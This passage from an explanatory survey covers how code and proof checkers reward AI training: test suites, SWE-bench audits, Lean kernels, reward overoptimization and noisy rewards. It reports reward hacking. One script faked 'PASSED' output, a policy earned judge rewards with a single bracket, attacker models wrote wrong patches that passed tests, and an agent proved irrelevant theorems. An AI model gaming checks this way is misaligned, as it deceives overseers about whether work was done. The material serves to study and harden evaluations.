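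The checker is also software with bugs. In the original version of this test set, it sometimes started as many as 128 processes for a small test file and crashed. In other cases, leftover compiled files made it test the old code instead of the model's. It also ran in the container where the model had just been working, so a script that replaced Python with a program that prints "PASSED" got full marks. Dan and colleagues now apply each patch to a fresh copy of the container before testing it.

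### Contest problems

Programming contest organisers write hidden tests to catch wrong programs and set time limits to catch slow ones. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports how reinforcement learning changed its models' results. The researchers simulated contests from the website Codeforces with the full test suites and the usual limits, and used only contests held after the models' training data ended.

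| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile among human competitors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, not trained to reason | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi: o1 with further training on programming | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, without programs that fail the public examples | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with its full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

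The clearest comparison is between o1 and o1-ioi, because o1-ioi is o1 after more reinforcement learning, mainly on hard programming problems. The extra training added 134 points. Discarding programs that failed the public examples added another 285 without further training. The jump to o3 is much larger, but the paper describes o3's training only in outline, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from programming tasks.

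The o1-ioi system also entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allows 50 submissions per problem and gives points for solving parts of a problem. For each part, the system wrote 10,000 programs, ran them on inputs it had generated, grouped the programs whose outputs agreed, and submitted the most promising. It scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. Choosing the 50 submissions at random would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362, just enough for a gold medal. The system had written good programs but could not reliably pick them out, which is similar to the gap between pass@1 and pass@k.

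When the researchers later gave o3 the same problems, it scored 396 with 50 submissions and a much simpler selection rule. On some problems, it checked its solution by writing a second program that was slow but obviously correct and comparing the two programs' outputs on small random inputs. The researchers had not designed this strategy and attribute it to reinforcement learning. A reward for passing hidden tests would encourage it, because a model that catches its own mistakes passes more often.

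### Repairs to real projects

Most programming work is changing existing code. SWE-bench, a test set from 2023, builds tasks of this kind from the history of public projects. In each case, somebody reported a bug, and a developer fixed it and added tests for the fix. SWE-bench gives the model the bug report and the project as it was before the fix, but keeps the developer's tests hidden. At least one of these tests must fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. Others must pass both before and after the repair, to check that the patch has not broken anything.

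This method yielded 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects without anyone writing a new test. But *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the checker runs only the test files the developer changed as part of the fix, so it may miss damage to other parts of the project.

Researchers also use tasks of this type to train models. SWE-agent-LM-32B, an openly released model, learned by imitating 5,016 attempts at repairing bugs that researchers had planted in real projects. Rajan (2026) explains in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* that each attempt was included because its patch had passed the task's tests. The model solves 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks. Measuring how much filtering by tests contributed to this score would require a comparison with a model trained on unfiltered attempts.

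Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compares a model before and after further reinforcement learning for coding. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, started with Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters that had already had extensive training of this kind.

| Test set | Kimi K3 | After further training (SWE-2) |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% |
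| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% |

The gains are similar on all four sets, so reinforcement learning could still add to the earlier training. A company reported these results for its own product. They are evidence about reinforcement learning for coding in general, not about rewards from tests alone.

### Programs scored by a measurement

Some tasks set a target for a quantity, such as run time. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes an example from the test set Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the model has to rewrite part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The checker first compares the new version's answers with the original's, then times both. The new version must be at least 5,000 times faster. Run time varies a little even when the same program runs twice, so this target is slightly less clear than a right answer. The checker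 reduces the variation by averaging the speed-up over several fixed cases.

Models can also be tested against the best code that experts have written. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, for which researchers at Berkeley deleted the central code from 48 published computer science projects. A model has five hours to write a replacement that performs better than the original. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 28 projects.

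A measured score can guide a search for better programs even if nobody retrains the model. Google DeepMind announced one such system, AlphaEvolve, in 2025. An engineer supplies a starting program and a function that scores any version of it. Language models propose changes, a computer runs and scores each new version, and the best versions go into a database. The next requests to the language models include programs from that database, so later proposals build on earlier successes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires.

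A numerical score suits this kind of search because it ranks imperfect programs. The search can keep a version that is 2% faster and try to improve it further, whereas a pass/fail test would give every version below the threshold the same score.

### How often wrong programs pass

HumanEval, the problem set on which OpenAI tested Codex, had only a few tests per problem. Gupta and Joshi report that when other researchers expanded its tests 80-fold, the measured pass@k of language models fell by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of a model's programs that stricter tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong, because the stricter tests had errors too.

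Rajan looked for similar gaps in 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, a language model read the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the correct fix, then tried to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the correct fix on 6 to 12 further inputs, and counted a task as hackable if any passing patch gave a different result from the fix.

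| Attacking model | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input that the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The first version of this study, from June 2026, put the rate for Sonnet 4 at 28.6%, and other papers still cite a figure close to that. The study corrected its rate after comparing the patches with the real fix, which showed that on three of the 14 tasks that had seemed hackable, the only "wrong" patches that passed were correct. Even in the corrected figures, a patch that behaves differently from the original fix may be a valid alternative, so the last column is the safer measure. The rate also depends heavily on the attacker, so it doesn't measure the tests alone.

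A model trying to solve the task will produce wrong patches that pass the tests, but less often than an attacker will. Rajan estimated how often this happens from the attempts used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B. Of 873 passing patches that were not identical to the correct fix, 19.4% behaved differently from it on an input the bug report described. Many of those differences were harmless, such as results in another order. A language model that reviewed them judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong repairs, including one that loaded only 400 of the 589 modules it should have. The same method gave 5.4% for a second training set and 2.3% for a third. No human checked these verdicts, and a few test inputs can miss errors, so the true rates may be higher.

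Having a language model write the missing tests often replaces one error, accepting wrong code, with another, rejecting correct code. In Rajan's experiment, 65 of 105 new tests (61.9%) failed on the correct fix. Some imported code from the wrong place, and others checked for the opposite of the documented behavior. A language model's predictions of whether a new test would catch a given wrong patch were also unreliable. Of the 61 "yes" predictions that could be checked by running the code, 31 were correct.

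Running the new tests solves most of this problem. A test is useful if the correct fix passes it and the wrong patch fails it, and a computer can check both. With this rule, a later version of the procedure produced a working test for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the training data. This rule requires a correct fix, which historical tasks have but new ones may not.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

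OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to fix problems with SWE-bench. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed fair. For a year and a half, developers reported scores on the benchmark with almost every major model. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives two reasons for dropping it.

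First, many tests rejected correct patches. Engineers examined the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 tries, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the original fix that other correct solutions might not share. One task was to add support for Python's type hints to a program that draws diagrams of code. Its tests imported a function by the name the original developer had chosen, `get_annotation`. The task description didn't mention that name, so a working solution that used a different one failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For example, one original fix dealt with three separate bugs, but the task description included only one of them.

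These percentages apply only to 138 tasks that a strong model found hard. Still, 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set of 500. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left 19% unsolved, so flawed tasks could account for most of the failures.

The other reason is that models had been trained on the answers. The projects are public, and all the leading models OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced one fix in full from a short hint. On another task, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 added the setting after recalling from the project's release notes that a later version had introduced it. Memory therefore helped most on the unfair tasks, where skill alone was not enough.

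OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice in July 2026, as reported in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. The common cause is that the tests come from developers who wanted to confirm that a particular fix worked. They had no reason to make the tests accept every other correct solution or catch every wrong one.

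Dan and colleagues then revised SWE-Bench Pro, repairing 391 of its 731 tasks and discarding 89. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. After one engineer corrected a task description, a second who hadn't seen the original task or its solution wrote a patch from the new description. The task stayed only if that patch passed. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version, which would be impossible if many of the remaining tests rejected correct solutions.

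It reveals much less about wrong solutions that pass. The engineers added almost no tests, and they discarded 33 tasks because the tests were too weak. In one of these, a function meant to store data could do nothing and still pass. Rajan deliberately looked for wrong patches that would pass on 100 of the 642 revised tasks, and found them on 23. Such patches seem to be rarer among real submissions. On DeepSWE, another set of coding tasks, the same kind of check confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 that had passed, all from five of the highest-scoring models. That is a minimum, because a patch counted as wrong only if several reviews by language models agreed.

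### Code that works and code that a maintainer would accept

A patch can pass perfect tests and still be poor software. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a C++ project, where the task was to create one function for printing warnings and use it everywhere. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line with the new function and sent the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output cannot detect the difference. But if somebody later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place.

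FrontierCode, a set of tasks from Cognition, grades whether the people who maintain a project would merge the change, that is, accept it into the project. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote the criteria themselves. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores 0, and the others get a weighted score for the criteria they meet. Some criteria concern matters that ordinary tests ignore:

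- The patch should change only what it needs to. A program checks which files it touches and how many lines it changes.
- The model's own tests should be able to detect the bug, so the checker runs them on the original, faulty code, where they must fail. The three median tests would not meet this criterion, because the faulty function passes all of them.
- The code should be readable and follow the project's conventions. A language model judges this according to the maintainer's written instructions.

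The second version, from October 2026, has larger tasks and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the same bug occurs in two places and the request mentions only one, the model should fix both. The reference solutions also had to improve on the changes that the projects adopted. They differ from those changes in 80% of the tasks, and one audit found a security hole in an adopted change.

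Claude Opus 5.5 had the best FrontierCode 2.0 score in October, 45.5%, and in November Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. Two models also have scores on the revised SWE-Bench Pro (V2). GPT-6 Astra gets 96.9% there and 42.8% on FrontierCode, and Kimi K3 gets 97.5% and 17.7%. So models that are almost equal at passing tests from detailed instructions can differ widely when they have to work out what a maintainer wants. Code quality explains only part of the drop, because the FrontierCode tasks are also harder to get working and the two benchmarks calculate their scores differently.

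Developers could use some of these criteria as training rewards and still use a fixed checker. A program can check automatically whether a change stays within a size limit and whether new tests fail on the old code. It cannot check readability in the same way, so a reward for readability would have to come from a model of someone's opinion.

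## Formal proof: checking every step by machine

Unlike a set of tests, a mathematical proof can cover all of a program's possible inputs. The website of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, gives an example about binary search, a common way to look up a number in a sorted list. A short proof shows that, for every sorted list the program accepts, if the search reports no match, the number is absent from the part of the list it searched.

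### What the kernel checks

Lean is a proof assistant, the most popular one among mathematicians according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. A complete theorem with its proof can be two lines long:

```lean
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line is the statement. P and Q are any two propositions, `h` is a proof that both are true, and the claim after the last single colon is "Q and P". The second line proves the claim by combining the second half of `h`, which proves Q, with the first half, which proves P, in that order. If the halves were swapped, Lean would reject the proof, because there would be a proof of P where a proof of Q is required.

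Checking a proof in Lean is much like checking that a program never puts text where a number belongs. A small program called the *kernel* does this, and Lean accepts no proof without it (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). People rarely write long proofs in the form that the kernel checks. Instead, they use *tactics*, small programs that each build a piece of the proof, for instance by simplifying an equation. A tactic can be complicated and have bugs, but the kernel checks whatever it produces, so a faulty tactic normally leads to a rejected proof rather than a false theorem.

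Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which stands in for any missing proof. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025), an introduction for programmers, uses it to "prove" that 2 = 2. A checker used in training has to reject every proof that contains `sorry`.

The kernel checks every step of the argument. The prime-number solution whose two errors cancelled would fail at the step that treats 9 as a prime, and a pattern noticed in small cases would not count as a proof. The kernel checks a proof against the theorem's statement and needs no answer key, so a model can train on theorems that nobody has proved.

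A formal proof needs far more detail than an ordinary one. Lean rejects an argument with a gap that no tactic can fill, even if any mathematician would accept the argument. Hales estimates the work on a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, at 20 person-years and 500,000 lines. But authors can build on earlier work by citing any of the nearly 300,000 theorems in Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

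### How AlphaProof learns

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learns to write Lean proofs much as AlphaZero learned to play chess.

AlphaProof needed a huge supply of statements in Lean because each theorem is a new starting point, unlike chess, where every game starts from the same position. Few such statements existed, so the team trained a version of Google's Gemini language model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, starting from about 2,500 that experts had translated by hand. To get more training examples, the team also had the model translate problems that already had an expert translation, and kept the results that AlphaProof could prove equivalent to the expert's. The finished translator turned about a million problems into 80 million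 Lean statements by producing many versions of each problem.

Many of the translations were wrong. In a test on 50 olympiad problems, the translator got 60% right overall, but only a third of the combinatorics problems. These errors did less damage than a faulty answer key would have, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement, and the kernel can correctly check a proof of it.

The policy is a neural network with 3 billion parameters. It first learned to predict code and mathematical text, then imitated about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. Its input is the current state of a proof, meaning the facts available and the goals still to prove. It suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs.

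A tree search like AlphaZero's tries out the suggestions. Lean runs each tactic and returns either the new state or an error. Some tactics split a goal into several parts that all need a proof. The search concentrates on the part that looks hardest. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, which favours short proofs, but after a split only the longest branch counts. If two tactics lead to a split and the parts need three and five more, the proof scores −7, not −10. This encourages the policy to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

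For each attempt, the system chooses a statement and selects at random whether to try to prove or disprove it. Disproving a statement means proving its negation, so the kernel can check that too. The system more often chooses statements that are new or that it solves only some of the time, and it searches longer on those where it has recently failed. When a search succeeds, the network learns to suggest the tactics in the finished proof and to predict the number of steps left. Failed searches contribute nothing to training, so AlphaProof's policy improves by imitating its own successes, as in STaR. Without the attempts at disproof, the false statements among the 80 million would produce only failures, and the network would learn nothing from them.

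If the search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof can train specifically for that problem. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of it, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. A copy of the network then gets the same kind of training on the variants and the original. Nobody has to know beforehand which variants are true, because the kernel checks any proof or disproof the search finds.

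### Olympiad results and their cost

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. They solved neither of the two combinatorics problems.

Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof. Each solution then took two to three days of training on variants of the problem, much more time than the contestants had. Some problems require an answer as well as a proof, for example "find all functions with this property". For these, Gemini proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

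Hubert and colleagues also tested AlphaProof on three larger sets: miniF2F (school competition problems), past olympiad problems other than geometry, and Putnam problems. They compared it with two open provers from 2025, Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which are language models that mix explanations in ordinary language with Lean code.

| System | Computation per problem | miniF2F | Past olympiads | Putnam |
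|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover Preview | not given | 80.7% | – | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | not given | 88.9% | – | 5.3% |
| AlphaProof | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| AlphaProof | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| AlphaProof with training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| AlphaProof with training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

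The Putnam column is the fairer comparison because all three systems' scores are for the same problems, whereas AlphaProof was tested on a corrected version of miniF2F. The system in the last row used a thousand times as much computation as the 12-hour search and solved about 15 percentage points more of the olympiad problems. Before any of these tests, the main training had taken about 80,000 TPU-days (4,000 chips running for 20 days), and translating the problems had taken another 100,000.

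Language models now earn full marks at the olympiad with proofs in ordinary language, so contests no longer show an advantage for Lean. Formal proofs have also become much easier to produce. *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) reports that translating research papers into Lean went from possible to easy in six months. Formalizing one theorem about fluid flow took roughly 48 hours and 414,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which according to Hales took 11 days and 13 million lines. *FLT* (Xena, 2026), a blog post by a mathematician who had been formalizing the same theorem, notes that it was the last one left on a well-known list of 100 formalization challenges.

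### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), another post on Xena, gives a plausible translation:

```lean
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because ℕ includes zero in Lean and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. The kernel would reject any proof of it, so the mistake would come to light. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because the kernel will accept the proof. This happened with a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nobody noticed that the Lean version was weaker than what Erdős had meant until an AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof of it.

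In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) looked for such mistakes in five widely used sets of Lean problems. One common source is that Lean's functions return a value for every input, even where ordinary mathematics leaves them undefined. Division by zero gives 0, and so does 2 − 3 in the natural numbers. A translator who forgets to write "x is not zero" can therefore change the meaning of a problem without getting an error. Other statements had contradictory assumptions, which make any conclusion provable. Some problems were already wrong before translation.

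Their automatic checks produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with a mechanical proof that something was wrong. The audit covered 13 versions of the five sets, so the same problem can count several times, and most findings are only warnings about risky patterns such as a possible division by zero. Neither number is therefore an error rate. Of the 398, 199 come from one set, ProverBench, and concern axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof and that a model could simply cite. FormalMath, the largest set, had 141 proven faults among 5,560 problems, so at most 2.5% of its problems had a proven fault.

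These faults can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that were impossible to prove as written. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover had solved none of them. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved three and Kimina-Prover solved two. On ProofNet, where some statements were too weak, corrections lowered the scores.

Mistranslations are hard to find automatically, because finding them requires knowing what the author meant. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for them in problems with known errors, it caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. This difficulty limits Lean's usefulness for checking ordinary mathematics. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates a model's answers into Lean and then tries to prove them. About 15% of the answers it accepts are wrong, a far higher share than for rule-based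 answer checkers. Lean's kernel very rarely makes mistakes, so most of these errors probably come from the translation.

Even a faithful formal statement may not be the theorem that matters. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of the 290 does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who knows only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily assume that the main theorem was checked. *ProofVMM* (2026), a paper on auditing Lean proofs, describes an AI agent that proved 21 theorems the kernel accepted, none of which contributed to the theorem it was supposed to prove.

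### Bugs in the checker

Lean can also have bugs. In versions before 4.20.0, a command that searches for useful theorems could report success when no finished proof had passed the kernel, because of a bug in the software around the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's published proofs depended on this bug. A model that makes many attempts could come across such a bug by chance, so the three proofs do not show that the model was looking for one.

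In 2026, AI models became good at finding bugs, and people found several in the kernel. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being asked, but thought the risk was serious enough to act on. The usual protection is to export a proof and run it through several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to have the same bug. Breitner went further and created con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem.

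### The Riemann hypothesis

These precautions soon had a major test. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude and written as 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathlib already contained the statement, which says that for every complex number $s$,

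$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\quad s\neq 1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12 .$$

The condition $s\neq1$ is there because the zeta function has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but Lean has to give it one.

The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof the next day, after four checks:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the statement in Mathlib.
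- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 separate modules.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the proof is exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several checkers, including Lean's own kernel and con-leche, accepted the exported proof. Sutherland also confirmed that it assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

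Con-leche checked the 17 million lines in less than four minutes. Nobody had to follow the argument to know that it was correct, but the certificate does not explain why the hypothesis is true. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) welcomes the result but insists that understanding is the goal, and expects mathematicians to reach that understanding together.

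We can learn little about training from the proof. In a letter that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that he had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting and found the right counterpart to that setting, and then "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The quoted passages do not mention how Anthropic trained the model. Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) had reported a failed attempt at the hypothesis by an unreleased version of Claude. The model proved that at least 67.2% of the relevant zeros satisfy the hypothesis, up from 41.6%, but Anthropic did not expect the techniques it used to lead to a full proof.

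The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually good case for machine checking, because its statement is short and uses definitions that experts had already examined. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, is much harder to state. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of it, but Xena points out that the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, mostly written by AI, and that nobody is known to have carefully checked them all. The best evidence that the formal statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the statement false.

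## Why a fixed checker withstands long training and random errors

Software tests miss bugs, answer checkers reject correct answers, and even Lean has had faults. Yet developers train against such checkers for thousands of updates, while the DeepSeek team used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 updates of R1. The usual explanation is that a learned reward model is accurate only for outputs like its training examples, and training moves the policy's outputs away from those examples. A fixed checker applies the same rule to every output, so checking that the boxed number equals 77 works just as well on a solution written in a new style.

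### When the learned reward rises and quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how a learned reward fails in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human judgments throughout training was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true quality. Smaller reward models learned to predict which of two replies the large model would prefer, using up to 90,000 of its comparisons. The researchers then trained a policy on a smaller model's scores and tracked how the large model rated the policy's replies.

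The smaller model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell. The name for this is *overoptimization*, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the stage at which raising the learned reward lowers the true one. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one, a measure of how far training has moved the policy. The true score, counted from zero at the start, followed the curve

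$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the early gains and $\beta$ sets how quickly they erode. The curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. At $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far from the start, the whole gain is gone. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their peak came later and was higher. A KL penalty didn't improve the curve in these experiments and only made the policy stop earlier along it.

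Random errors in the learned scores would not explain the fall. If each score were the true quality plus an independent random error, then under mild assumptions outputs with higher scores would still be better on average, though by less than the scores suggest. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mostly to outputs unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model would learn to score longer answers higher, and the policy would keep writing longer answers after length had stopped helping. New comparisons on the policy's latest outputs should reduce the problem, and the formula predicts a gain of $\beta d\log k$ from spreading them over $k$ rounds, but the researchers did not test this.

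*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve for methods that train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model, so the decline is not specific to one algorithm.

### A rule and a judge on the same problems

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared a fixed rule with learned judges by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on a large set of mathematics problems. One run used only Math-Verify's rules. In other runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model re-examined the answers that the rules had rejected, as TinyV does.

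One of these judges was an ordinary reasoning model, and another was the same model after extra training in marking answers. On a fixed set of rejected answers, the extra training raised the share of correct answers the model recognized from 49% to 62%, and the share of its accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%.

At each checkpoint, GPT-4o marked the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions as a reference. For roughly the first 450 updates, the specially trained judge's rewards matched these marks. Then the judge's rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's marks did not, and towards the end of the run those marks fell steeply. The policy had learned to produce worthless outputs that the judge accepted, such as a single bracket. When rules alone determined the reward, it stayed close to GPT-4o's marks throughout.

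| Reward | Best average on six mathematics benchmarks | Reward departs from GPT-4o's marks |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.0% | – |
| Rules only | 55.0% | No |
| Rules, then ordinary judge | 57.3% | No |
| Rules, then specially trained judge | 55.6% | Yes, after about 450 updates |

The accuracies come from the best checkpoint of each run, so the table doesn't show the later collapse.

The comparison only partly supports the usual explanation. The ordinary judge is also a learned model, yet its reward stayed reliable and the policy did better than with rules alone. A third judge, which gives its verdict without written reasoning, also stayed very close to GPT-4o's marks. Simple tricks fooled the ordinary judge in separate tests, so Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find them. The experiment does show that accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide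 to which judge will stay reliable during training.

Although the rules never changed, they also became less accurate as models improved. They rejected 22% of correct answers on the hardest problem set, and they rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers. A policy cannot earn reward from a wrong rejection, so it loses training signal but gains nothing to exploit. The loss can be large, and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a strong model-based checker becomes highly important when answers are hard for rules to compare.

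### A long run predicted from its first half

If a reward stays accurate, longer training should keep helping. Khatri and colleagues found that with a fixed checker they could even predict by how much. They described the pass rate $R_C$ after $C$ GPU-hours of training by

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. The other three parameters come from fitting the curve to the run:

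- $A$ is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches.
- $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computation that gives half of the total gain.
- $B$ determines how steeply the curve rises.

If $B=2$, for example, the model has made 50% of its eventual gain at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 80% at twice that amount of computation and 90% at three times.

In the main test, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to the end. The measured pass rates on 1,000 held-out problems closely followed the prediction. A larger model's results up to 45,000 GPU-hours also matched a curve fitted to its first 16,000. Three repeats of a shorter run gave values of $A$ that varied by about 0.02 in either direction. The success depended on the training recipe as well as the checker, since some other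 recipes became unstable.

The study has no run with a learned reward model, so it can't show that the fixed checker made the gains predictable. A smooth rise in the training reward also proves little by itself, because the learned reward rose steadily in the overoptimization experiments too. The rise is easier to trust here because rule-based mathematics checkers seldom accept wrong answers, so a high pass rate normally means that most answers are correct. Accuracy on AIME 2024, which was not part of the training, also improved throughout the run.

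### What random errors do to the average update

Even a checker that makes many mistakes can guide training if they are random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, showed that the direction of learning then depends on a single number. Let FPR be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong attempts that the checker accepts, and FNR the false-negative rate, the share of correct attempts that it rejects. Then

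$$J=1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR}.$$

A correct attempt earns an average reward of $1-\text{FNR}$, and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference between them is $J$. GRPO subtracts the same group average from both and divides both by the same standard deviation $\sigma$. On average, the advantage of a correct attempt therefore exceeds that of a wrong one by

$$\frac{J}{\sigma},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{q(1-q)},$$

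where $q$ is the share of all attempts that the checker accepts. There are three cases:

- If $J>0$, correct attempts become more probable and accuracy rises.
- If $J=0$, the checker accepts correct and wrong attempts equally often, so training has no direction.
- If $J<0$, the checker accepts wrong attempts more often than correct ones, and training makes the policy worse.

Suppose that a policy solves a hard problem 1% of the time, and that the checker accepts 5% of wrong attempts and rejects 20% of correct ones. For 1,000 attempts, the expected numbers are:

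| | Attempts | Accepted | Average reward | Average reward minus overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | +0.7425 |
| Wrong | 990 | 49.5 | 0.05 | −0.0075 |

$J$ is 0.75, so the average update favours correct attempts even though about 86% of the rewarded attempts are wrong. The 49.5 wrong attempts that pass become more probable, but the 940.5 that fail become less probable, and their combined effect is larger.

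Training by imitation gives the same result. If a model exactly imitated its accepted attempts, each round would multiply the odds of a correct attempt by $0.80/0.05=16$. Its accuracy would rise from 1% to 14%, then 72%, then 98%.

The faulty checker slows learning by more than $J$ alone suggests. At this success rate, the advantage gap would be 10.1 with a perfect checker, but with the faulty one $\sigma$ is 0.233 and the gap is 3.2. Most of this loss comes from false positives, which increase $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the rewards that GRPO divides by.

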